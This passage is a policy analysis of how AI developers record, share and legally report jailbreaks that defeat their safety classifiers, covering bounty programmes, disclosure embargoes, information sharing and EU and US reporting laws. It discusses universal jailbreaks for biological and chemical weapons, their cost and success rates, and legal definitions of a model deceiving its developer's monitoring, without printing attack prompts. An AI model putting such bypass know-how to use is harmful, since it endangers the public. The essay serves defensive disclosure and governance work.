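Someone who stole the records of 20 residual vulnerabilities, complete with instructions, could use all of them without doing the work that would otherwise stop weaker attackers. An employee could also leak or sell the records, which becomes more likely as more people need them for their jobs.

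Even a public summary could help attackers. They could infer from the sample record that about three weeks of expert work against that classifier is likely to succeed, which they couldn't have known beforehand. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards report internal partly because the details might help attackers.

The developer can reduce the harm from a stolen record by storing the jailbreak prompts separately, as Common Criteria evaluators do with their test documentation. People who set priorities or review the "residual" label rarely need the prompts. The developer has to keep them anyway to check that old jailbreaks don't work on new versions, so recording the effort and assumptions alongside them adds little to what a thief could already steal.

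The more specific a public summary is, the more dangerous it is. OpenAI already says in the Astra card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, so an attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that one exists. An attacker gains more from knowing which safeguard is weak and how long it took to defeat. If a weakness is hard to fix and easy to find again, the developer could withhold even the fields marked public in the sample record until it has a fix.

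AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which the public sees statistics on how many jailbreaks each model has, how severe they are and how long they take to fix. A reader could then see that a developer had left six severe weaknesses open for three months, without learning where they were. The statistics wouldn't show whether the developer had labelled the weaknesses correctly. An independent reviewer would need the full records to check that, much as METR needed unpublished material to assess Anthropic's reasoning on automated research.

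### The risk of legal liability

Developers may also fear that their records will be used against them in court. AI Frontiers quotes legal scholars who warned in 2024 that documenting a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Records of residual vulnerabilities are especially awkward because they show that the developer knew about a weakness and chose to leave it open. If someone exploits the weakness and causes harm, the victims' lawyers could present the record as proof that the harm was foreseeable.

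Some evidence suggests that this concern influences developers. AI Frontiers reports that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models, and retreated from that position after public criticism. The testimony shows that liability matters to the company, but not that it keeps fewer records because of it. The article also suggests that fear of liability may help explain why some developers ignore reports of jailbreaks, though understaffing would explain it too.

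Avoiding records is legally risky. Negligence generally covers risks that a careful company should have known about, not just those it knew about. Testers who found a jailbreak have their own notes, and an outside researcher who reported one has a copy of the email. Such evidence could prove that the developer was warned, and a developer without its own records would have nothing to show that it took the warning seriously.

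A good record could help to show that the developer took reasonable care. In the sample record, the developer tested the jailbreak with three experts, explained why it expected attackers to fail, added a second line of defence and set a date to reconsider. A court might still find that the developer should have done more, but it could judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time. The record would count against the developer if nobody had acted by the review date, or if the developer had changed its description of the anticipated attacker to a weaker one just after the test.

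The objection that written records expose developers to liability is strongest for developers that don't intend to follow up on what they write down. For the others, the risk is smaller, though even a careful record can contain a sentence that looks bad after an accident. Legislators could protect such records from use in lawsuits, which would encourage candour, but victims might then lose the best evidence of what the developer knew. A narrower protection could cover only records that the developer had shown to an independent reviewer before the harm occurred. Developers have less freedom to avoid keeping records where the law already requires them to report incidents or assess risks.

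## Who should be told, and how much

A developer's record of a residual vulnerability can help others only if the developer shares it, so the developer has to decide who may see it. An outsider who finds a jailbreak faces a similar decision, and may first have to find a company willing to take the report. Both can split what they know into three levels of detail: that a weakness exists, how much effort an attack takes, and how the attack works.

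### What each recipient needs

The developer needs the method because its engineers have to reproduce a jailbreak before they can block it, but most other people can act on less detail.

| Recipient | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | How to block the technique | Method and success rate |
| Other affected developers | How to block it on their own models | Method and success rate |
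| Governments | Whether to test the safeguard, warn likely targets or ask for restrictions | Effort and likely harm; the method only for official testers |
| Customers | Whether to switch off a feature or add their own checks | Existence, affected features and temporary measures |
| The public | Whether to believe the developer's claims | Existence, and effort in general terms |

A bank that uses an AI agent to run some of its servers can restrict the agent's permissions as soon as its staff learn that a jailbreak affects such agents. The staff don't need the jailbreak prompts to do this, and giving them out would create another place from which the prompts could leak.

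Knowing that a bypass exists is not enough for a government to decide how to respond. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* relays the account of David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. Sacks said that officials warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak wasn't serious. Both sides agreed that a bypass existed. To decide what to do, officials also needed to know what an attacker would gain from it compared with using other models, but Anthropic published its full comparison only after the suspension.

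### Coordinated disclosure in software

Software companies and security researchers have an established process, called coordinated disclosure, for deciding who learns what about a flaw, and when. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the product. The company confirms it and prepares a patch while the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo. The company then releases the patch, and the researcher can publish. According to AI Frontiers, embargoes traditionally lasted a few months, and researchers could still privately tell others affected by the flaw. CERT/CC has coordinated such reports since 1988 and arranges fixes when a flaw affects several companies.

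The end date gives the company a reason to act, since the flaw will become public whether or not the patch is ready. Publication also helps some attackers, who can sometimes build exploits from a public report or from the patch itself, as Anthropic notes in its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic nevertheless cites the security community's long-held view that defenders gain more, because they learn what to fix.

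### Why safeguards are harder

That argument is weaker for jailbreaks, which may have no complete fix. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that data rather than a programmer's logic shapes machine-learning models, which often makes their vulnerabilities harder to pin down. A fix for the reported prompts may miss their variants, so an embargo that lasts "until the fix" may have no clear end.

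Unlike a company whose customers install its software, the developer of a hosted model can update a classifier for all its users at once. This removes one of the main reasons to publish a weakness, which is to persuade customers to update. Publishing still lets others check the developer's claims and helps customers protect themselves while a fix is incomplete. The developer of a downloadable model can't update the copies people already have.

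Many jailbreaks also work on more than one company's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its information systems, asks researchers to report a vulnerability separately to every AI organisation it affects. For a jailbreak, this could mean finding the right team at five companies and negotiating five sets of terms. If one company blocks the technique in two days and another needs two months, publishing after the first fix endangers the second company's users. But if the finder has to wait for every company, one that never replies can keep the jailbreak secret indefinitely. A fixed deadline gives slow companies some time and lets the finder publish once it passes, even if some haven't replied.

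Evidence of a jailbreak can be dangerous too. A researcher can prove that a software flaw is real by making the program do something harmless, such as opening a calculator. To prove that a jailbreak unlocks help with biological weapons, the finder may need to obtain the forbidden answer, store it and send it to somebody. Obtaining it violates the developer's usage policies, and AI Frontiers warns that the legal protections companies offer security researchers may not clearly apply, since companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Sending only the prompts and letting the developer generate the answers is safer, but if the developer changes its classifiers before trying the prompts, the finder can't show what the model originally produced.

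### The British guidance

In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute published advice on adapting software disclosure to weaknesses in AI safeguards. The institute presents this advice in *From bugs to bypasses*. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, explains that the two bodies considered Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. They drew partly on the institute's experience judging a public red-teaming competition.

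Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations. A programme should have a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders to look for more. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique identifier.

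Reproducing a jailbreak may take several attempts. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026) requires a reported prompt injection to work at least half the time. The jailbreak in the sample record above works on about 3 attempts in 10 and would fail such a test. Yet if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it ten times has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. A programme for jailbreaks would do better to ask for the success rate than to set a high minimum.

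The NCSC and the institute also warned that sorting and managing reports takes considerable work, and that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Developers need mature security processes first, or they may mishandle the reports. The guidance left open how to reward participants, how to handle attacks that work across several models, and how public a programme should be. Developers have since answered these questions in very different ways.

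### The programmes now open

Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for universal jailbreaks that defeat their biological safeguards. The companies' own pages mention only biology, although AI Frontiers describes both bounties as also covering chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who finds a jailbreak for chemical weapons may therefore not qualify for a bounty.

| Programme | Who can take part | Top reward | What finders may disclose |
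|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | No jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic |

Under terms dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model with the current classifiers, so they can test without breaking its rules. The maximum reward is lower than the $45,000 Anthropic reported in February, and the terms don't explain the difference. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose almost anything else. Anthropic may use, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

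OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme in July and doubled the reward to $50,000. Since 27 July, it has accepted only jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, though it may have told participants of a later change. The invitation requires a non-disclosure agreement but doesn't give its terms. In the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied the agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications. That round promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to get answers to all five test questions with a single prompt. Anyone who later found a different jailbreak could get only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, and so had less reason to report it.

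Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI can pay over three times as much for exceptional critical findings in ordinary software as for a universal jailbreak. A bounty also reflects how many people can find such flaws and what other buyers would pay, so the difference doesn't mean that OpenAI considers jailbreaks less dangerous.

Anthropic's cyber programme on HackerOne is much more open. AI Frontiers reports that anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can also send it to other affected companies. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who wrote the article, suspect that Anthropic chose different terms for cyber and biology because of outside pressure after Fable 5's suspension, not because the risks differ in severity.

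Another, better reason for secrecy may be that instructions for producing a pathogen stay dangerous for decades, whereas a software exploit loses much of its value once people patch the software. That would justify keeping the model's biological answers secret after the jailbreak stops working, but it is a poor reason to forbid the finder from ever saying that a universal jailbreak existed, took 60 hours to develop and went unfixed for a month.

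People outside the private programmes have fewer options. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty. Anthropic excludes them from its ordinary security bounty too, but its HackerOne policy gives an email address for reporting them. This partly answers the complaint in AI Frontiers that people outside the bounties have nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. But an address doesn't guarantee a reply, or legal protection for someone who broke the usage policy to find the problem.

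### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability disclosure programmes they have. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak with screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Someone at the company may have read and used the report, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

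Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report them through its products. In 2024, OpenAI gave a similar explanation on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties. It said safety issues don't suit a bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to use a separate form. OpenAI has since opened bounties for biological jailbreaks, which suggests that a company can pay for reports of problems even when they are hard to fix.

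Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's premise that a fix takes a long time, since some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right, it has all the more reason to hear about a jailbreak early. Its argument would justify offering no deadline for a fix, but not giving researchers no channel to explain the method.

When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product options, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal in their country. Google did not acknowledge the first kind of report and warned that it might not act on the second. Neither option let them describe a technique. Google can still use these buttons to learn what ordinary users run into, and they reach far more people than a bounty does. But they are unsuitable for reporting a universal jailbreak, because the technique matters much more than any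 single answer it produces.

### Passing a report between developers

A finder who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with one company may be unable to warn the others, but the company can do so through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, as well as threats and dangerous capabilities (*FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

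The forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), testified to a congressional subcommittee that the forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suppose a participant in Anthropic's biology bounty finds a jailbreak that also works on models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The participant can't tell the other three companies without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can tell OpenAI and Google through the forum, but SpaceXAI isn't a member, so its customers would depend on Anthropic contacting it separately, even though FAR.AI found SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 among the cheapest leading models to jailbreak.

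Sharing within the forum is also voluntary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* makes clear. Members can have commercial reasons to hold back, because quickly reporting a jailbreak helps competitors protect their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the firms to publish how much they use the channel. Even a count of the jailbreaks each member sent and received would help, and it wouldn't reveal any techniques.

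### Telling governments

After Fable 5's suspension, Anthropic voluntarily promised the US government that it would quickly investigate any significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse it identifies and notify the appropriate officials. It also promised to let them test the safeguards it builds in response, send them its threat intelligence reports before publication, and take part in a government clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities set up under an executive order of 2 June 2026.

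Anthropic didn't define "significant" or set a deadline, so it could wait weeks, or decide that a jailbreak falls just short of significant, without clearly breaking its promise. A shared severity scale could supply a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed such a scale, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

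Developers may also tell governments about less certain findings. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes voluntary briefings on new capabilities, emerging threat models and preliminary red-teaming results, and calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage them. Preliminary results give officials time to prepare but are easy to misread. A developer that reports an early bypass should state how many people tried, what access they had and what it still doesn't know about the effort involved.

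Governments can also give developers information in return. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. An intelligence agency might know how much time and money such a group has. If these exceed what the developer assumed, a residual vulnerability may already be exploitable, and the developer has no other way to find out. The agency could tell the developer that the assumption is too low without revealing how it knows.

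Briefing a government is risky because officials could leak a method or overreact to it, and an intelligence service might want to use it. Most officials should therefore be told only how much effort an attack takes and what harm it would likely cause. A testing body such as the US government's CAISI also needs the method, to check whether the new safeguard blocks it.

### A clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers first change their own programmes. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but people who find a vulnerability could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers. Reporting channels would stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, with published criteria for judging severity.

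A longer-term proposal is for an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The developers would have a limited period to fix the problem. The organisation would then help finders publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on each model. Finders would have to prove their identity before submitting a report.

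*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and co-authors, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and better ways to distribute reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process, now provides part of this. Researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released it in July 2026, according to AI Frontiers. It is at an early stage and depends on AI developers responding.

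A clearinghouse would save a finder from having to approach five companies separately. But it would also collect the most dangerous jailbreaks in one place and send them to more people. If each recipient had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a method during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6 per cent with three recipients and 18 per cent with ten. The clearinghouse could lower this risk by testing each jailbreak itself and sending the method only to developers whose models it affects. Governments could at first be told only how much effort the jailbreak takes and how severe it is.

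Strict secrecy can also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers choose to post their findings on X instead of accepting indefinite silence. Some users of the forum Hacker News objected to the terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, and one who was interested in the subject wrote that signing the non-disclosure agreement was a lot to ask. A few comments can't show how many skilled people stay away, but each one who does may leave a jailbreak unreported or publish it before anyone has blocked it. Developers therefore have to weigh the leaks that such an agreement prevents against the reports it discourages.

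### Publishing a weakness that is still open

Embargoes work best when a fix is coming. But suppose the developer in the sample record expects blocking its 21-point jailbreak to take at least six months. The jailbreak is residual because the safeguard only has to resist Moderate attackers.

Publishing the method would be reckless, because the effort needed for the attack would fall to 1 point and the developer would have no fix to offer. It is harder to decide whether to publish that the weakness exists and how much effort it takes to exploit.

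There are good reasons to publish both the existence of a residual vulnerability and the effort needed to exploit it. Customers could limit what they let the model do, and governments could prepare for an attack. Outsiders could also challenge the "residual" label, which the developer has an interest in using. If the developer announces that a bypass takes experts about three weeks, a hobbyist who did it in an afternoon can point out the mistake. The hobbyist could not do this if the developer had announced only that a weakness exists.

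But the same figure may help an attacker decide where to spend money. Suppose a group would gain $100,000 from a working jailbreak and would have to pay $20,000 for a month of expert work. If it thinks the work has a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected gain is $10,000, so it doesn't try. If it then reads in the developer's summary that two out of three experts succeeded within 24 days, and takes this as a two-thirds chance, the expected gain rises to about $67,000, which is more than the work would cost.

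A biology graduate working alone might read the same summary and give up. Effort figures tend to discourage the attackers that the safeguard was designed to stop, and to encourage stronger ones who were undecided. This is a serious drawback for a residual vulnerability, because only stronger attackers can exploit it.

Publishing the figures can also make them out of date. An expert who knows that a jailbreak exists, and which safeguard it defeats, will waste less time on ideas that lead nowhere. If this cut the work from about a month to two weeks, the score for time would fall from 4 to 2 and the total from 21 to 19. The attack would then be within reach of Moderate attackers, and the vulnerability would no longer be residual. With the same time saving, a jailbreak that scored 24 would fall only to 22 and stay residual.

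A developer can check for this before publishing by rescoring the attack for someone who has read the proposed summary. By this test, the sample record marks too much as public. The developer should probably withhold the test results and the classifier's name, since lowering the attack's score by two points is enough to change the verdict.

The developer could instead publish the minimum effort that any jailbreak it knows of requires. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* already does something like this for whole models. It reports that FAR.AI's searches produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 for less than about $14,000, which helps buyers compare models but doesn't confirm that an attacker who spends $15,000 will succeed. Publishing figures for weaker models is riskier. Reporting that Grok 4.5 can be jailbroken in one domain for $24 shows attackers which model to target, although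 they probably already know techniques that cheap. Similarly, the developer whose safeguard has the 21-point jailbreak could announce that it knows of no bypass within reach of a Moderate attacker. Customers could plan around that, and a hobbyist with an easier bypass could still contradict it.

However, stating a minimum effort doesn't prove that the developer scored the attack correctly. Outsiders have to take the claim on trust unless someone independent has seen the method and repeated at least part of the work. Publishing the effort required but not the method is therefore safest for weaknesses far above the threshold, where the "residual" label is least likely to be wrong. For weaknesses close to the threshold, a confidential reviewer has to do most of the checking, and the developer could publish the reviewer's verdict without the score.

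The secrecy should have a limit, or a developer could avoid scrutiny by never finishing the fix. The developer and the reviewer could agree at the start that if the weakness is still open after, say, six months, the reviewer will disclose that it exists and how long the developer has known about it, even if the method stays secret. If even that disclosure would be too dangerous, the developer should restrict access to the capability that the jailbreak unlocks.

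## What the law requires developers to report

Developers can mostly keep a residual vulnerability private without breaking the law. The main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois generally require an incident report only after something harmful has happened, and none requires one merely because someone has found a way past a safeguard. The EU's voluntary code of practice comes closest to such a requirement. Developers who follow it describe their safeguards to a regulator before release and keep the description up to date.

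### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These companies must test the models adversarially, document the tests, and assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate.

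As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A jailbreak that nobody has misused has led to none of these, so the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident. The word "indirectly" probably covers a jailbreak that helps someone who later kills a person, but the developer has to report it only after the harm has occurred.

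According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code of practice gives developers 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity. They then provide updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The initial deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model's weights, and ten days for a death. The five-day deadline apparently applies even if nobody has yet come to harm.

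The code's model reports matter more for residual vulnerabilities, because a regulator could learn from them of a weakness that nobody has exploited. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market, and commit to keeping the report up to date. The detailed measures call for a description of the safeguards' limitations, and for an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks.

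However, the developer decides what is material. If it already assumed in its justification that no attacker will spend six weeks on a jailbreak, it can argue that discovering a six-week jailbreak doesn't undermine that justification. It could then leave the weakness out of the report as "residual", although the AI Office can challenge the assumption if the developer states it clearly in the report. The public sees even less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only "as necessary".

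Developers may still have to keep records of weaknesses they don't report, such as known jailbreaks. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission considers it essential to track possible warning signs before an incident, because such information is easily lost or overwritten.

### Three state laws with one definition

California passed the first of the three state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White). Illinois passed the third, SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy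 Alert (2026).

All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and require them to report any "critical safety incident". The definition is the same in each law and covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
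- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen without harm to anyone, and it covers deception by the model, not a user tricking the model. Even theft of the weights is reportable only if someone is hurt.

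A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

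These conditions exclude much of the misuse that jailbreaks make possible. Suppose a criminal jailbreaks a model, directs it through every stage of an attack on a bank, and causes $2 billion in damage. The damage is large enough, but the attack doesn't meet the condition about cyberattacks because a human supervised it. A prosecutor could argue that the jailbroken model evaded its developer's control, though it would be more natural to say that the criminal evaded that control.

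The laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a competitor's chatbot gives it too. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, by contrast, counts other AI models as available tools, so a jailbreak could score zero on it and still contribute to a catastrophic risk under state law.

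The laws differ more in their deadlines and recipients.

| State | Who receives the report | Deadline | First annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | From 1 January 2027 |
| New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | From 1 January 2028 |
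| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours after having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | By 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This rule depends on the same definition of a critical safety incident, so it doesn't clearly apply to a dangerous jailbreak that has not yet led to one.

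The public can't obtain the incident reports through freedom of information requests. It sees only annual summaries in which the states combine and anonymise the incidents. Members of the public can also report incidents, but an outside researcher whose jailbreak report a company ignored would first have to show that a critical safety incident had occurred.

### Indirect duties under the state laws

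The state laws still forbid a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knows of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons doesn't have to announce it, but it would be taking a serious legal risk if it kept saying that it knew of none.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer's framework promises to tell the government about every universal jailbreak, the penalty for breaking that promise can be up to $1 million in California and, for repeated violations, up to $3 million in New York and Illinois. This penalty doesn't apply to a promise made only in a blog post. Because developers can be penalized for breaking promises in their frameworks, they have a reason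 to keep the frameworks vague.

In Illinois, the framework requirement and annual independent audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, as McDermott explains in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own rules on jailbreaks could therefore ask for its records of residual vulnerabilities.

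The audit covers compliance with the transparency requirements and the developer's framework, not whether the safeguards are strong enough. An auditor could find that the developer recorded and reviewed a jailbreak as promised, even if the jailbreak still works. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so the public might learn that the developer broke its rules without learning which weakness was involved.

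California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. These employees need reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, but they don't have to wait until someone is harmed. This protection probably doesn't extend to outside participants in a bug bounty, who aren't employees and may have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

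### The federal clearinghouse

US federal policy relies largely on cooperation. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Under section 2(d), the clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software vulnerabilities, confirms they are real, and helps prioritise and distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

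The order doesn't mention jailbreaks. The clearinghouse seems meant for flaws in software such as a hospital's database. AI models increasingly help to find such flaws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the details sparse, but thought participants might use AI tools to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. A jailbreak of a hosted model doesn't fit this process well, because the developer fixes it on its own servers and has no patch to distribute.

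Anthropic's promise to join the clearinghouse therefore might not cover jailbreaks, but its separate promise to notify officials of significant ones does.

Section 3 of the order sets up another voluntary arrangement, through which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using a classified test of what they can do. Officials with early access might find a weakness in the safeguards on their own, but the order doesn't require developers to disclose weaknesses they already know about.

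The order also specifies that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Congress could still pass a reporting law, and the government still imposed export controls on Fable 5 ten days later. A developer with no federal duty to report a jailbreak can therefore still lose the right to offer its model freely because of one.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Unlike the AI laws, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, distinguishes exploitable vulnerabilities from actively exploited ones. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions, and actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

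From December 2027, manufacturers must not put products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the market. Since September 2026, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. According to the glossary entry *Actively exploited vulnerability*, the manufacturer notifies a national computer security response team and ENISA within 24 hours, then sends further reports at 72 hours and after fixing the flaw. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that US agencies track. Neither category includes a flaw that only a red team has used.

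The Cyber Resilience Act's definition of "exploitable", like the one in Common Criteria, refers to the conditions in which people use the product, but the Act doesn't specify how strong the adversary is. A weakness that only a well-funded group could use might therefore be residual in a Common Criteria evaluation and exploitable under the Act.

Certification could narrow this gap. Under EU law, products certified under a European cybersecurity scheme can be presumed to comply with the requirements their certificate covers. According to the Act's recitals, the Commission should consider how this would work for EUCC, a scheme based on Common Criteria. A product with residual vulnerabilities could then pass EUCC certification and be presumed compliant.

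Whether the Act applies to an AI model depends on how people use it. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) covers software and hardware products, components sold separately, and any remote data processing that the product needs to work and the manufacturer is responsible for. A model that runs on the developer's servers and answers questions in the developer's phone app seems to qualify as part of the app. A model that people use only through a website is harder to call a product. If another company builds an app on a model it rents, the app is a product, but the model may fall outside the Act because that company neither designed it nor controls its development. A model sold as a download could itself be a software component.

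The Act may not cover a jailbreak even when it covers the model. The glossary entry requires that a malicious actor be using the flaw to breach the security of users or other affected people. Prompt injection that steals a customer's emails clearly meets this condition. A customer who persuades the model to explain how to grow a pathogen hasn't breached anyone's security yet, however dangerous the answer is. The Act is therefore more useful as an example of how to separate the two kinds of vulnerability than as a law on AI misuse.

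### A six-week jailbreak

Suppose that in February 2027 a team of experts hired by a large developer finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons after six weeks. The developer has signed the EU's code of practice and offers the model worldwide through its own app. Its monitoring shows no misuse. A month later, someone posts the complete technique online, but the developer still has no evidence that anyone has used it.

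| Regime | After the experts find it | After the technique leaks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No incident report, but the developer must document the test and reduce the risk | No incident report, but the developer must reassess the risk |
| EU code of practice | The model report may need an update if the finding undermines the developer's justification | The model report almost certainly needs an update |
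| California's SB 53 | No incident report | No incident report |
| New York's RAISE Act | No incident report | No incident report |
| Illinois' SB 315 | No incident report, and no audit until 2028 | No incident report, and no audit until 2028 |
| US executive order | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No notification | No notification until there is reliable evidence of malicious use, and then only if the Act covers the jailbreak |

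The leak could let attackers copy in an afternoon what took six weeks of expert work, but the only new reporting duty it clearly triggers is the update under the voluntary code. The developer would struggle to argue that its earlier justification still holds, because it can no longer rely on the jailbreak being hard to find. In the three states, the developer must also avoid misleading statements, so it may have to correct a published claim that its safeguards stop novices.

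Suppose someone uses the leaked technique to make a toxin that seriously injures 20 people and kills one of them. Under the code, the developer has ten days to report the death to the AI Office. The three state laws still don't seem to require a report, because they define catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 victims. One could argue that the same risk had materialised on a smaller scale, but a developer that didn't report it would have a good defence. Most developers would surely call the police anyway, which these laws allow.

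The six weeks make no difference under the state laws, which treat a jailbreak that takes ten minutes the same as one that takes a year until someone is harmed. This avoids arguments about how strong an attacker to expect, but it also means officials get no warning of weaknesses that could soon become easy to exploit.

### Should developers report weaknesses before harm?

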